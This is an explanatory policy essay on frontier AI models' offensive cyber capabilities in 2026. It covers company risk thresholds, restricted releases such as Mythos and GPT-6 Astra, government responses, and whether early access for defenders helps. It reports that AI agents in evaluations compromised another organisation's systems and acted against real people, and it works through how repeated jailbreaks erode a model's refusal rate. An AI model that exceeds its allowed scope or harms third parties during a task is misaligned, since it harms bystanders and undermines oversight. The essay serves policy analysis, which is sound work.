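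The proposed threshold was useful for bringing companies into line but not as a warning, because models had crossed it three months before the paper came out in July 2026. The higher levels require a model to find flaws without human help and to break into a well-defended network unaided. One automated system had already found 203 confirmed zero-days in open-source software. About six weeks after the paper appeared, OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra, which later solved Zero Energy. The levels were meant to give warning of several stages of progress, but within months almost none were left for models to cross.

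### How the companies define the danger

OpenAI defines its cyber thresholds by what a model can do. A model is "High" if it removes existing bottlenecks to large-scale attacks, for example by automating whole operations against reasonably well-protected targets. It is "Critical" if it can either find and exploit zero-days of every severity in many well-protected critical systems without human help, or plan and carry out new kinds of attack on such targets when given only a general goal.

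A model reaches Google DeepMind's September 2025 cyber threshold if it gives enough help with high-impact attacks to cause "additional expected harm at severe scale". Version 3.1 of the company's *Frontier Safety Framework*, from April 2026, still includes cyber among its misuse levels. According to *Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework v3.1*, the update raised the security standard for misuse risks and added earlier "tracked" levels for some risks, which prompt assessment and safeguards before a model reaches a critical level.

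Anthropic's February 2026 policy had no cyber threshold. An earlier version had described the ability to automate sophisticated attacks as a possible serious risk but left the threshold undecided, and the February version dropped the category. Anthropic has revised the policy four times since then, and the latest version of its *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), 3.4, took effect on 8 July. Later that month, Anterola and colleagues still described Anthropic as having no cyber threshold, but the wording they cite for cyber is from February.

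Whether a model crosses a harm threshold depends on who gets access and how good the defences are. A company might release a very capable model only to a few vetted customers and calculate that it adds too little harm to cross the threshold. If thieves then copied the weights, that calculation would no longer hold. So it makes sense to use a capability threshold to decide when strong security must be in place, and an estimate of harm to decide how widely to release the model.

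### Restricted release in 2026

Anthropic restricted access to Mythos Preview although its policy did not require it to. When it announced the model on 7 April, it gave access only to selected companies and organisations that maintain widely used software, under a programme called Project Glasswing, so that they could look for flaws before attackers had a comparable tool. AISI's tests soon supported the judgement that the model was a large step up in cyber capability.

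Anterola and colleagues use this case to show why companies need a shared threshold. OpenAI had a threshold, classified GPT-5.5 as High, and introduced safeguards and an access programme for trusted users. Anthropic had no threshold, so its model, though more capable, triggered no procedure. Anthropic still restricted its release more than OpenAI did. The argument for a threshold is that the next decision would not depend on the company's judgement at the time, when a competitor may be about to release something similar.

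Anthropic later moved from withholding a model to selling one in two forms. According to its November announcement, Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2 are the same underlying model. Fable is generally available with strong cyber and biology safeguards, while organisations in cybersecurity or biomedical research have to apply for Mythos. Anthropic therefore relies on Fable's safeguards to keep the public from using abilities that the underlying model has.

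OpenAI's threshold changed how the company handled GPT-6 Astra. On 7 August, OpenAI's *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) announced that the company could not rule out that Astra had reached the Critical level, and that it was pausing any internal work with it that did not meet stricter security rules. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026), published on 1 September, concluded that Astra had reached that level. The model had scored 100% on a benchmark of known flaws, but those flaws might have appeared in its training data. OpenAI therefore built a new test from 20 more recently disclosed flaws, and Astra used two previously unknown flaws while solving it. Experts also watched it find new flaws in a well-protected browser and operating system.

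Two days later OpenAI released Astra to the public, according to OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026). The release came less than a month after the August announcement, despite the Critical rating. OpenAI at first limited the model's advanced cyber abilities to a small group of testers, and planned to extend them to defenders through a programme called Daybreak Blue. AISI published its independent support for the rating on 1 December, three months after the release.

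The restriction on everyone else depends on the model refusing forbidden requests and on other systems catching those it doesn't refuse. In OpenAI's tests with jailbreaks, Astra refused 91.5% of forbidden cyber requests, compared with 59% for GPT-5.6 Sol. If an attacker could try ten jailbreaks, each with an independent 8.5% chance of working, at least one would work 59% of the time. A refusal rate above 90% therefore doesn't mean that criminals' access falls by 90%. The attacker's real success rate should be lower than 59%, because OpenAI also uses classifiers that block harmful exchanges and sets stricter limits for suspicious accounts.

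Testing models this capable is itself risky. In July 2026, AI agents in one of OpenAI's cyber evaluations compromised another organisation's systems. In August, AISI reported that agents had acted against real people during one of its own tests. *Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities* (2026) explains that AISI paused its highest-risk cyber tests, tightened internet access and added live monitoring, and could resume most evaluations around the start of October. During the pause, the British government had less new evidence about the models it most needed to understand.

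### Government responses

In Britain the results reach officials quickly. AISI works with the National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC), the government body that advises organisations on cyber defence, and the NCSC reviewed the design of Zero Energy. The NCSC warned in *A major step change in AI's offensive cyber capability demands a response* (2026) that progress in AI "changes the risk calculus for all organisations". Constantin reports that the NCSC told organisations to reassess their resilience now. AISI's work with the NCSC is close to what Whittlestone and Clark recommended in 2021, which was to tie measurement to a department that can use it.

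The British government is also trying the models itself. *When AI Leaves the Lab* describes the Government Cyber Coordination Centre's work to find out how frontier models can safely help defend public services. The NCSC runs the centre with the science and technology department. In the United States, the June order on a classified cyber benchmark and early government access took a similar approach, with developers cooperating voluntarily.

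These governments reacted to what models could do in tests, without waiting for a disaster. So far, though, they have mostly issued advice, run tests and asked for access. They can issue advice within days of a test result, but a hospital or water company still has to find the money and staff to follow it.

### Whether a head start helps defenders

Giving defenders the best models first can lower net harm because a fix protects everyone who installs it, while an attacker has to break into each target separately. Paul Chichester of the NCSC makes this case in Expert Insights' *Frontier AI Models Are An Opportunity For Security Teams*. He reports that the British government is finding flaws that "would have taken weeks or months to find". OpenAI applied the same idea when it gave security professionals a limited preview of GPT-5.5 Cyber, which ITPro's *AI is getting better at security* describes.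 OpenAI's *GPT‑6 Cyber* later introduced a model for finding flaws and developing fixes.

The objection is that once a flaw is found, somebody still has to confirm it, write a repair that does not break anything else, and get users to install it. When AISI used AI to look for weaknesses in its own cloud systems, the methods that took more human work gave more useful results. A small charity with one part-time technician may get a long list of flaws it cannot fix. Attackers don't have to work through such a list, because one unrepaired flaw may be enough. They are also already using AI. Expert Insights reports that Google disrupted a campaign built on a zero-day exploit developed with AI.

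An invented example shows how much the benefit of giving defenders early access depends on users installing repairs. Suppose a new model can find 1,000 serious flaws, and defenders get it six months before attackers have anything as good. Defenders find 800 of the flaws, software makers repair 720, and users install the repairs on 60% of the affected machines. If all the flaws matter equally, the head start has removed about 43% of the exposure.

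Publishing a repair also reveals the flaw to attackers. In the example, 40% of machines still lack the 720 repairs. If publication makes attackers 2.5 times as likely to succeed against those machines, the benefit disappears. With 95% of machines updated, the benefit would disappear only if attackers became 20 times as likely to succeed. Early access is therefore a strong policy for browsers, phones and cloud services, which mostly update themselves, and a weaker one for medical devices and factory equipment, which owners seldom take out of service for updates. For those, a government would do more good by paying to replace them or separate them from the internet than by finding more flaws in them.

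The head start is also short. AISI estimated in July that open-weight models performed about as well on cyber tasks as closed models released 4 to 7 months earlier, compared with 6 to 10 months through most of 2025. AISI's *Kimi K3.1 Pro performs comparably to Claude Mythos 5* (2026) found that the gap had stayed roughly the same. The Chinese company Moonshot AI published Kimi's weights in November, five months after Mythos 5 came out. The two models did about equally well on three new ranges, and neither completed AISI's hardest range.

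If the gap stays the same, an open-weight model as capable as GPT-6 Astra will arrive between January and April 2027. It could probably solve Zero Energy, and no company could withdraw it or keep its safeguards in place. To finish in time, an organisation that needs a year to replace its weakest systems would have had to start between January and April 2026. That was before OpenAI released Astra, and most of that period was also before Anthropic announced Mythos Preview.
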